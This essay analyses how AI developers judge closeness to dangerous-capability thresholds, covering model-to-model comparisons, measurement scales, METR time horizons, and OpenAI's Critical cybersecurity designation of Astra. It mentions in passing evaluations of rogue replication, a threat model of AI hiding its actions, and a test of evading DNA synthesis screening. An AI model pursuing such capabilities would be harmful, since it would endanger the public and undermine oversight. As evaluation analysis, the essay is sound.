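Developers sometimes assess a new model by comparing it with one they have already tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relied heavily on comparisons with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview for biological and chemical risks with its full set of methods, including red-teaming by experts and trials with human participants. It gave Opus 4.8 only the automated tests. Because Opus 4.8 didn't appear more capable than Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated its earlier conclusion about novel weapons. It also wrote that its two reasons for placing Mythos Preview below the automated research threshold "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8.

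Such reasoning can be sound even if the threshold is vague. If one model is below the threshold and a new model is no more capable in the relevant respects, the new model is below it too. All four theories allow this inference, because it holds wherever the threshold is. But if the new model is slightly more capable, or if the developer can't tell the two apart by testing, the developer needs the small-step premise to reach the same conclusion.

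Opus 4.8 mostly fits the sound pattern. It scored 0.470 on the virology questions, while Mythos Preview scored 0.574. But Opus 4.8 did better on two of the biological tests. On a task about getting dangerous DNA past the screening used by gene synthesis companies, it succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic blamed a grading script that had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was better at ranking RNA sequences too, but Anthropic added a measure covering only the top-scoring sequences, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer that looks for explanations only when the new model scores higher will tend to conclude that it is no more capable.

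The comparison is less clear for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. It scored 162.1 on the company's index of general capability, and Mythos 5, Anthropic's previous frontier model, scored 161.3. The 95% intervals were about four or five points either side. Anthropic correctly called the two scores "statistically indistinguishable", but several such comparisons in a row can hide a large change. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the index can reliably separate models only when they are about 6 points apart. If each new model scored 0.8 points higher than the last, the index could not distinguish any model from its predecessor, but after eight releases the newest would be 6.4 points ahead of the original, a difference the index could detect.

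A developer could therefore cross a vague threshold without making a comparison that looked wrong, by testing one model thoroughly, finding it below the threshold, and then calling each successor comparable to the one before. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this with Opus 5. It judged Opus 5 to be below its automated research threshold partly because its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic relied on automated tests and a comparison with Mythos 5.

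With CB-1, comparisons between models have led Anthropic to be more cautious. It had "conservatively treated" Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having CB-1 capabilities, and because Opus 5 was broadly more capable, it treated Opus 5 the same way. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. Anthropic can extend this precaution from model to model without determining where the threshold lies, and doing so is consistent with all four theories. But extending it to more models doesn't show that any of them has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic never established that Sonnet 4.6 had crossed it, a reader can't infer that Opus 5 has just because Opus 5 is more capable.

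The cautious approach will block some legitimate research that the company would have allowed if it had been sure the model was below the threshold. It also gives the company less reason to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. In May, Anthropic explained that it had put better tests for novel weapons ahead of improving its CB-1 tests because it already applied CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier.

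### What can stop the drift

Developers can keep small differences from adding up unnoticed by comparing every new model with the same earlier model. According to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, Anthropic does something like this by using Claude Opus 4 as a practical reference point and applying the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level to models with similar or greater general capabilities. "Similar" is vague too, but the doubtful cases will always be models about as capable as Opus 4, however many models the company releases.

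Comparing new models with a fixed reference model has limits. A small model with special training in virology might be weaker than Opus 4 in general but more dangerous in the respect that matters. It is also easier to justify applying safeguards by this kind of comparison than to justify withholding them. A developer can argue that its newest model is still below a threshold by comparing it with an old model that was clearly below it, but the comparison becomes less informative as the developer's models improve. At some point the developer has to test the new model itself.

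Anthropic's policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and to publish an analysis of any model that is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks". The second requirement is meant to guard against unexamined gains in capability, but a long series of small improvements might never trigger it, even if the last model were far more capable than the first. This is because "significantly" is vague, and each model whose risks Anthropic publicly analyses joins the group used for comparison.

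Reassessment at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a significant change. It helps only if the developer repeats the expensive work, such as trials on people, instead of carrying forward its previous conclusions. The people judging the results should also see them without the previous model's results, because comparing each model with the last makes every small step look harmless. They may still find a borderline case, but they will be judging how much the model helps.

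## Can the distance to a threshold be measured?

Calling a model "close" to a threshold implies a distance between the two. Test scores may not measure that distance, because they can show which of two models is more capable without showing how much more. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four types by how freely people can change the numbers without losing information.

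| Scale | Permitted relabelling | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any, if different things keep different labels | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Which of two gaps is larger, and by what factor | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | How many times as much | Length |

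A statement about values on a scale is meaningful only if no permitted relabelling of the scale changes whether it is true. For example, it isn't meaningful to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the gap between 10°C and 30°C is twice the gap between 10°C and 20°C on both scales (20 degrees against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit).

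### Why "halfway to Critical" has no meaning

The levels in safety frameworks form ordinal scales, which show order but not distance. Someone could number OpenAI's levels 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical, or 0, 1 and 10. The order is the same in both, but halfway from High to Critical would be 1.5 in one numbering and 5.5 in the other, and OpenAI's framework describes no ability that matches either number. In its system card for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI used the levels only to show order. It treated the model as High in biology and wrote that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

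The gap between two levels can also differ between fields. In cybersecurity, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical about seven months after it first launched a model at High, but this doesn't show that a model at High in biology is seven months from Critical.

Test scores can have the same problem. Suppose a developer sets thresholds at 40 and 80 on a test, and a model scores 61. The model is 21 points above the lower threshold and 19 below the upper one, so it seems nearer the upper one. If the developer squares every number, the thresholds become 1,600 and 6,400 and the score becomes 3,721. The order hasn't changed, but the model is now 2,121 above the lower threshold and 2,679 below the upper one, so it seems nearer the lower one. Unless the developer can explain why the original points measure ability better than their squares do, neither result is good evidence of which threshold the model's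 ability is nearer. Stevens listed raw test scores under ordinal scales in a 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

### Risk matrices

Risk analysts have long worked with ordinal levels. Many use a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for likelihood and severity into an overall rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

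In an invented example, a risk matrix rates probability as high at 10% or more and severity as high at 1,000 deaths or more. An 11% chance of 1,100 deaths gets the top rating. A 9% chance of 10,000 deaths gets only a middle rating, even though its expected toll is 900 deaths, compared with 121 for the first risk. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when more severe risks are less likely. That is plausibly true of AI misuse, since small frauds are far more common than attempts to build biological weapons.

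Like risk matrices, capability levels put very different cases under one label. A model just above the threshold for High and a much more capable model just below the threshold for Critical are both labeled High.

### Are Stevens's rules too strict?

Statisticians have argued about Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using scale types to decide which statistics researchers may compute. A strict reading of Stevens forbids averaging ordinal data. But he conceded in 1951 that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that ignoring the rule often led to "fruitful results".

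Velleman and Wilkinson also retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord. A professor who supplies football shirt numbers is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. He protests that the numbers are only names, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the accusation. The average makes sense because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. Lord concluded that the right analysis depends on the question.

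His point supports using the relabelling test for dangerous capabilities. A score of 61 is nearer to 80 than to 40, but safety staff want to know whether the model's ability is nearer to one level than to another, and the squared scores describe that ability just as well as the original ones. R. Duncan Luce, whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote for the opposing side, warned that in such cases "our substantive conclusions will depend on which arbitrary representation" we chose.

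Velleman and Wilkinson would judge a method by whether it works in practice. A developer could try to meet that standard by showing, for instance, that when a model came within ten points of a line, a later model usually crossed the threshold within six months. So far there have been few crossings, and OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without having found that either model had crossed the threshold.

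### Benchmark percentages and human percentiles

A percentage on a benchmark, or standard test, gives the exact share of problems solved, but it is a poor measure of distance. Velleman and Wilkinson ask where percentages would fit among Stevens's types of measurement scale, since they can't go below 0 or above 100. A model that improves from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its failures, while one that gains the same ten points from 89% to 99% has removed ten elevenths of them.

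As with uplift, which of two improvements is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as factors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at its own research tasks between March and October. The estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The improvement was slightly larger on the shorter tasks in percentage points (23 against 22), but larger on the longer tasks as a factor (2.7 against 2).

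Developers also compare models with people, for example by reporting that a model beat 90% of experts. Such comparisons pass the relabelling test, because squaring everyone's score doesn't change who beat whom. But the gap between two percentiles shows how many people fall between them, not how much ability separates them. If experts' abilities follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes 0.25 standard deviations of improvement, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1. Percentiles also can't distinguish between two models that both outscore every expert, even if their abilities differ greatly.

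### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, and that models soon reach the top of each benchmark. The research group Epoch AI deals with both problems by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index is best read as an interval scale, like Celsius. Its zero is arbitrary, so a model scoring 160 isn't twice as capable as one scoring 80, and no model can be "90% of the way" to a threshold. A ten-point gap can be meaningful if ten points represent the same difference in capability at the bottom of the index as at the top, as its statistical model assumes.

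Comparisons between rates of progress rely on the same assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This ratio would stay the same if the index used a different unit or zero point, but it would change if the scores were relabelled to put those at the top further apart.

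Points on the index have no obvious connection to danger, so people translate them into a more familiar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. This is some evidence that the two measures agree about distance as well as order. But both are based on benchmarks, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures distance correctly for other kinds of work.

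### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to a unit of distance. METR times people on software tasks, estimating the time where it has no recording, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate.

Hours form a ratio scale, but the distance to a threshold can still be counted in either hours or doublings. The invented model from earlier, with a time horizon of 16 hours, is 50% of the way to its 32-hour threshold in hours. In doublings, counted from one minute, it has completed about 9.9 of the 10.9 it needs, or 91%. Counted from one hour, it has completed four of five, or 80%. The percentage depends on where the counting starts, but the model is one doubling short in every case. A developer therefore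 gives more reliable information by reporting the gap in doublings than by reporting a percentage.

Some doublings may represent more progress than others. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take different skills than moving from two-day to four-day tasks. The main reason to count in doublings is that they have come at a fairly steady pace, which makes them useful for forecasting.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested how far the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. If the estimates were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An upward shift of that size would put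 a model measured at 16 hours past a 32-hour threshold.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

The gap between two models is easier to measure than the gap between a model and a fixed number of hours. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The older GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the newer model's was still longer by about the same factor, but both models moved closer to any threshold stated in hours.

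### How METR argued from a margin

METR has used time horizons to argue that models were safely below two levels of concern. One was the ability to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off very rapid progress. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people.

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create either danger. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Readers therefore can't tell from this conclusion whether future models will improve by more than that. METR later acknowledged that it would be better to define the period of development by time or computing power, to avoid circularity.

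For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore asked what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months.

1. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. This was in line with the earlier trend.
2. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had a model this capable 60 days earlier.
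3. It took a figure near the top of the resulting forecasts, the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Allowing for other reasonable ways to extend the trend, it set an upper bound of 20 hours.
4. It judged that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still be too weak for either danger.

The 20-hour bound was nearly three doublings above the model's measured time horizon, but it wasn't the threshold. METR described its levels of concern as capabilities and gave neither of them a figure in hours, so nobody could calculate how far the model was from them. The last step of METR's argument didn't require that distance. If models stay below 20 hours, and 20 hours is below the danger level, then models stay below the danger level, however far away it is.

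The fourth step was a judgement, and METR gave several reasons for it. Carefully checking AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, so a tenfold speedup would need almost full automation. METR also expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% one. Models also did worse in messy real settings, and some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

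The argument also relied on the trend continuing, and METR said it couldn't rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or a large increase in computing power. METR hadn't independently verified OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model.

METR's bound had looked generous in November, but by March 2026 it was no longer far from the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. This doesn't refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, and METR had changed its tasks since making it. METR had expected this sort of difficulty, writing in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that extending the GPT-5 approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

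### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. The model also succeeded at nearly everything in the suite. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If two models can do almost all the tasks, testers may still see which is better but can hardly tell by how much. In April, Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

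METR had found signs of the limit in late 2025, when it calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real model had achieved on each task. The horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR took this as a conservative estimate of how far its suite could measure, though it warned that picking the luckiest result on each task pushed the figure upward. Both figures were below the 20-hour bound that METR was using in the same report.

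METR published an update on November 20, 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

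Longer tasks raise the limit on what the tests can measure, but timing people on work that takes weeks is expensive. The more METR has to estimate those times, the more a gap measured in hours depends on the estimates.

Open-ended work is also hard to measure because nobody can check it automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are more like real research, where someone has to decide what is worth doing, but human time is a poor measure of their difficulty. A researcher with no good ideas may do no better in four weeks than in two, so "one doubling" has no clear meaning here.

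### From the proxy to the threshold

A proxy evaluation can measure how far a model is from a particular score on that test. To convert this into a distance from the capability threshold, a developer has to know which score corresponds to the threshold and how changes in the score correspond to changes in what the model can do in the world.

Suppose that a threshold requires novices to have a 50% chance of completing a ten-step laboratory procedure with a model's help. The developer tests single steps and finds that novices using the model get each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, novices need a success rate of about 93% on each step to have a 50% chance of completing all ten. The single-step score is therefore 86% of the required score. But 80% success on each step gives only an 11% chance of completing the whole procedure, about a fifth of what the threshold requires.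 Raising the success rate on each step to 90% would increase that chance to 35%. A developer that watched only the single-step score could think the model was close to the threshold, and then be surprised by how fast the danger grew.

Software benchmarks may overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, or about five doublings. If a threshold concerned real research, a model that seemed one doubling short on the benchmark could be about six doublings short in practice. Some of the difference arises because METR's task times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous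 tasks and faulty tools, so his exact ratios are uncertain.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause disasters. He points to differences between the benchmark and real work that METR itself lists. A computer can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the careful use of limited resources. His conclusion seems too sweeping, since models with longer time horizons have generally been more useful in practice, and METR treated the benchmark only as a rough upper bound in its argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But his criticism is a good reason not to treat a model's distance from a threshold on the benchmark as its distance from a threshold in the real world.

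A developer could learn how real effects change as test scores rise by running trials with people on several models whose scores it already knows. The results would hold only within the range of scores those models cover. If the threshold is vague, the distance to it will still be a range. For example, if acceptable cutoffs for "significantly help" run from 10 to 30 percentage points of uplift, a model that gives exactly 8 points is between 2 and 22 points short.

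## What does "close" mean when a threshold sets several conditions?

A threshold with several conditions may require a model to meet all of them, require it to meet only one, or call for an overall judgement that weighs them together. A model with the same test results can therefore be well below one kind of threshold and past another.

One of Anthropic's threat models has three conditions that must all hold: people rely heavily on the AI system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Only the last concerns ability, so a company could bring an unchanged model closer to meeting all three by giving it more work and access to more systems.

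Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. Either the company's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. To conclude that Opus 5 was below this threshold, Anthropic had to argue that neither condition was met.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made an overall judgement about biology. It ran four tests related to its High level, Astra beat the indicative threshold on three, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. That count depends on how OpenAI scored the tests and which ones it included. On one of the three, Astra scored 63% against a mark of 80%, and it passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, a sensible precaution that raised the score to 90%. OpenAI is also considering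 retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may now be too easy for models. Without those two, Astra would have passed one test out of two.

The way conditions combine also affects how hard it is to rule out a crossing. If a threshold requires a model to meet all three of its conditions, the developer can rule out a crossing by showing that the model clearly fails one. If meeting any one condition is enough, the developer has to show that the model fails all three. Suppose the developer gives the model an independent 20% chance of meeting each condition. The model then has a 0.8% chance of meeting all three, but a 49% chance of meeting at least one. In practice, a model that is strong in one respect is usually strong in others, so the difference is smaller.

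### Two models and three dimensions

In an invented example, a threshold requires a score of 10 on each of three dimensions (autonomy, breadth and reliability). Model A scores 9, 9 and 9, and Model B scores 10, 10 and 4.

| Way of judging | Model A | Model B | Which is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | None | Two of three | B |
| Total shortfall | 3 points | 6 points | A |
| Largest shortfall | 1 point | 6 points | A |
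| Any one condition is enough | 1 point short | Already across | B |
| An average of 9 is enough | Already across | 1 point short | A |

If the threshold requires all three conditions, neither model has crossed it, and which one is closer depends on how they improve. If every score rises by a point a month, Model A will cross in one month and Model B in six. But if customers can make Model B reliable by adding software that checks its work, Model B may cross in an afternoon.

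The number of conditions a model meets is an imperfect measure of closeness because it depends on how the drafter divided them up. If the drafter had split reliability into four conditions and Model B failed them all, it would meet two of six conditions instead of two of three, with no change in its abilities.

The shortfalls depend on the scale. If the reliability scores are only ordinal, a tester could relabel 4 as 9.5 and 9 as 9.9, and leave 10 as it is. Model B's total shortfall would drop to 0.5 points and Model A's to 2.1, so Model B would now be closer to the threshold. Relabelling wouldn't change which conditions each model meets.

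### What "dangerous" suggests about the rule

Linguists call adjectives such as "healthy" multidimensional because health depends on several things, such as blood pressure and freedom from disease. Sassoon argues in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy* that these adjectives and their opposites tend to combine dimensions differently. By default, a person is healthy only if she is healthy in every relevant respect, but one illness is enough to make her sick.

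Sassoon's evidence comes from phrases with "except", which sound natural only after a general claim. "Healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds fine, while "sick except for normal blood pressure" doesn't. She asked people recruited online to rate how natural such phrases sounded for 18 pairs of opposites, with 25 people rating each phrase, and corrected for negated phrases sounding less natural anyway. The ratings suggested that something tends to count as "safe" only if it is safe in every respect, but as "dangerous" if it is dangerous in just one. The tendency to require only one respect was stronger for "dangerous" than for any other adjective except "dirty".

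People who hear that a model is close to a dangerous capability threshold may therefore assume that one more alarming skill would take it across, which is wrong for any threshold that requires several abilities together. Sassoon's participants rated short phrases about everyday subjects, so her study didn't test whether people make this assumption.

### Combining dimensions without a common scale

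D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss another of Sassoon's proposals for words like "intelligent": someone is intelligent if she does well enough in a certain number of respects. They object to using such a count for comparisons. A model that scores 9, 9 and 9 and one that scores 1, 1 and 1 both meet none of the three conditions, so a count would rank them equally, although the first is ahead on every dimension. Sassoon's proposal may still be right about when to call someone intelligent, but a developer that reports only how many conditions a model has met leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge how close the model is to the threshold.

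D'Ambrosio and Hedden's own account uses aggregation functions, which are rules for turning positions on each dimension into an overall ranking. They think several rules are often acceptable for the same word, and that this makes comparisons vague. For example, a developer could give each dimension a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and compare the models' weighted shortfalls. Model A is closer if reliability has more than a sixth of the weight, and Model B is closer if it has less. If any weight for reliability from a tenth to a third is acceptable, it is vague which model is closer, even though the scores are not in doubt and the threshold has an exact cutoff on every dimension.

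A result from the theory of voting limits which rules are possible. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands. D'Ambrosio and Hedden replace the voters with dimensions. Applied to models and thresholds, the demands are:

1. The rule works for any combination of scores.
2. If one model is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
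3. The order of two models depends only on their own scores, not on any other model's.
4. No single dimension always decides the order.
5. The result ranks every pair of models and never goes round in a circle.

No rule for ranking models across the dimensions meets all five demands if there are at least three models, each dimension gives only their order, and the dimensions have no common scale.

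Majority rule, for example, can rank models in a circle. Suppose that on three dimensions Model P scores 3, 2 and 1, Model Q scores 2, 1 and 3, and Model R scores 1, 3 and 2. P is ahead of Q on two dimensions, Q is ahead of R on two, and R is ahead of P on two. A developer could avoid circles by ranking one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every dimension, but that rule would leave most pairs unranked, including Models A and B.

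A better option is to put the dimensions on a common scale. If a developer can say how many points of breadth one point of autonomy is worth, it can add the scores, and Arrow's proof no longer applies. If every dimension has a true zero, as length does, the developer can multiply the scores instead, and the ranking won't depend on the units. With equal weights, Model A then scores 729 and Model B 400. Multiplication suits thresholds that require every condition, because a model with no ability on one dimension scores zero overall. With either method, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

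Real thresholds often mix dimensions measured on different kinds of scale, such as a number of hours and a rating by experts. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), Hedden and Nebel argue that combining such dimensions seems impossible only because of too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways of doing it. An overall ranking would then be possible, though having so many ways to produce it could leave it vague. Panels face a further difficulty because several people each have to weigh several dimensions. In *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (2002), List extends Arrow's result to such groups and finds a risk that a single dimension will dominate the outcome.

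A developer can still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that spells out its conditions. The developer can check each condition separately, then see whether the model meets all of them, or any one, as the threshold requires. This doesn't involve comparing autonomy with reliability. Arrow's result is a problem for the claim that one model is closer to the threshold than another.

The philosopher Ruth Chang would say that Models A and B might be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is ahead and they aren't equal. Suppose an expert can't say which is closer to the threshold. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to Model A would put it ahead. But if its first score rose from 9 to 9.1, the expert probably still couldn't say, which suggests that they weren't equal. Chang also denies that such pairs are incomparable. A model that scores 1, 1 and 1 is clearly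 further from the threshold than Model B, so those two are comparable, and a series of small improvements could turn the weaker model into Model A. She finds it hard to believe that one tiny improvement could make two comparable things incomparable.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden allow for views like Chang's but suspect that these cases are actually cases of vagueness. Her argument resembles the sorites paradox, since it also assumes that a small enough step can't make the difference. On either view, a developer that ranks Model A ahead of Model B has measured the dimensions and also chosen how to weigh them.

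### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. Both concern hardened systems, which have extra defences against attack. The first requires the model to find previously unknown flaws in many such systems and turn them into working exploits. The second requires it to devise and carry out new attack strategies against such systems from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". Each condition has several parts, and a model must meet every part of a condition to satisfy it.

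On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinions, but published no scores. On September 1, OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra "meets" the threshold. Because meeting either of the two conditions is enough to cross the threshold, OpenAI could have ruled out a crossing in August only by showing that Astra failed both.

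OpenAI hasn't said which condition Astra meets. Its explanation and the tests its experts supervised both follow the many-systems condition. In those tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, ran separate tests. The table below compares the wording of the many-systems condition with the evidence in OpenAI's system card.

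| Wording | Published evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and built working attacks on both | Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI is withholding the product names while the flaws may be unfixed |
| "of all severity levels" | The attacks on the browser and operating system were serious, and Astra found severe flaws in Irregular's tests | OpenAI gives no breakdown by severity |
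| "many" | One browser and one operating system in the expert tests; 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware | How many separate systems this covers, and how many would be enough |
| "hardened" | The operating system had a hardened configuration, and the browser was the official release | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| "real-world critical systems" | The targets included browsers, phones and cloud databases | Whether all of these count as critical |
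| "without human intervention" | Experts supervised, but could not offer ideas or steer the research | How much checking by experts counts as intervention |

The browser test shows why the last row is hard to settle. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Nobody told Astra how to do it, but a person had noticed the problem and set a new task, which a strict reader could call intervention. It seems fairer to call it a correction to the test, because the experts had supplied the wrong version.

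There is also some evidence that Astra meets the whole-attack condition. It solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, solved six and averaged 27%. But the condition requires hardened targets, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones, which also counts against Astra on this condition.

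### OpenAI's looser paraphrase

When OpenAI announced the designation, it said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This description is easier to satisfy than the threshold in three ways. It leaves out "all severity levels", so a model that could exploit only minor flaws would fit. It changes "critical systems" to "well-protected systems", which could include systems that matter little. And it rules out only a person guiding each step, so a model that needed help with one step in twenty would fit, although the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention.

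OpenAI's tests were stricter about autonomy than its paraphrase of the threshold, because the experts could not guide any step of the research. The published evidence about the importance of the systems and the range of severity supports the paraphrase better than it supports the threshold.

Most people probably saw only the paraphrase. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated it almost word for word on the day of release. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese gives reporters the same paraphrase. Axios also describes the designation as a finding that Astra poses a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI's finding was about capability, and it believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) changed "many" systems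 to "multiple", which could mean two.

### Was the designation right?

The best evidence for OpenAI's decision is that Astra found flaws nobody had known about. A model can do well on a benchmark by recalling published attacks, and OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on known browser flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

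The improvement was also broad. Astra solved 86 of the 226 Irregular challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI also tested both models on its own set of 22 targets, modelled on types of software it uses internally. Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on that software for its security, so these targets aren't good examples of hardened critical systems, but the results suggest that Astra's success wasn't limited to one browser and one operating system.

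Testing also has practical limits, because proving that a model can break into many critical systems would require letting it do so. Astra took about two days for the browser and half a day for the operating system, so an attacker who could run many copies might break into many targets.

But more time and more copies may not help against the best defences. In Irregular's tests, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", which would explain how Astra succeeded against hardened targets in OpenAI's tests but failed against fully hardened ones in Irregular's. The threshold's wording is "hardened", not "fully hardened", so OpenAI's reading is defensible, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had explained the difference.

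OpenAI's two descriptions of the operating system test also differ slightly. The September 1 announcement describes an attack that combined several flaws, while the system card mentions several flaws but says Astra used one of them to complete the attack. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but outsiders have only these descriptions to rely on.

On the published evidence, Astra can do the kind of work that the many-systems condition describes, mostly alone. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is less clear. This evidence was enough to justify Critical safeguards, especially since meeting either condition would be enough. It is weaker support for the word "meets", unless "many" is read generously or OpenAI has further unpublished results.

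OpenAI had called its High designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex precautionary, but it did not say the same of Astra's designation for cyber abilities. OpenAI's wording is less careful on biology. The system card's summary says OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the High level, but the detailed section says only that OpenAI is treating the model as High and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

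### Why Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2

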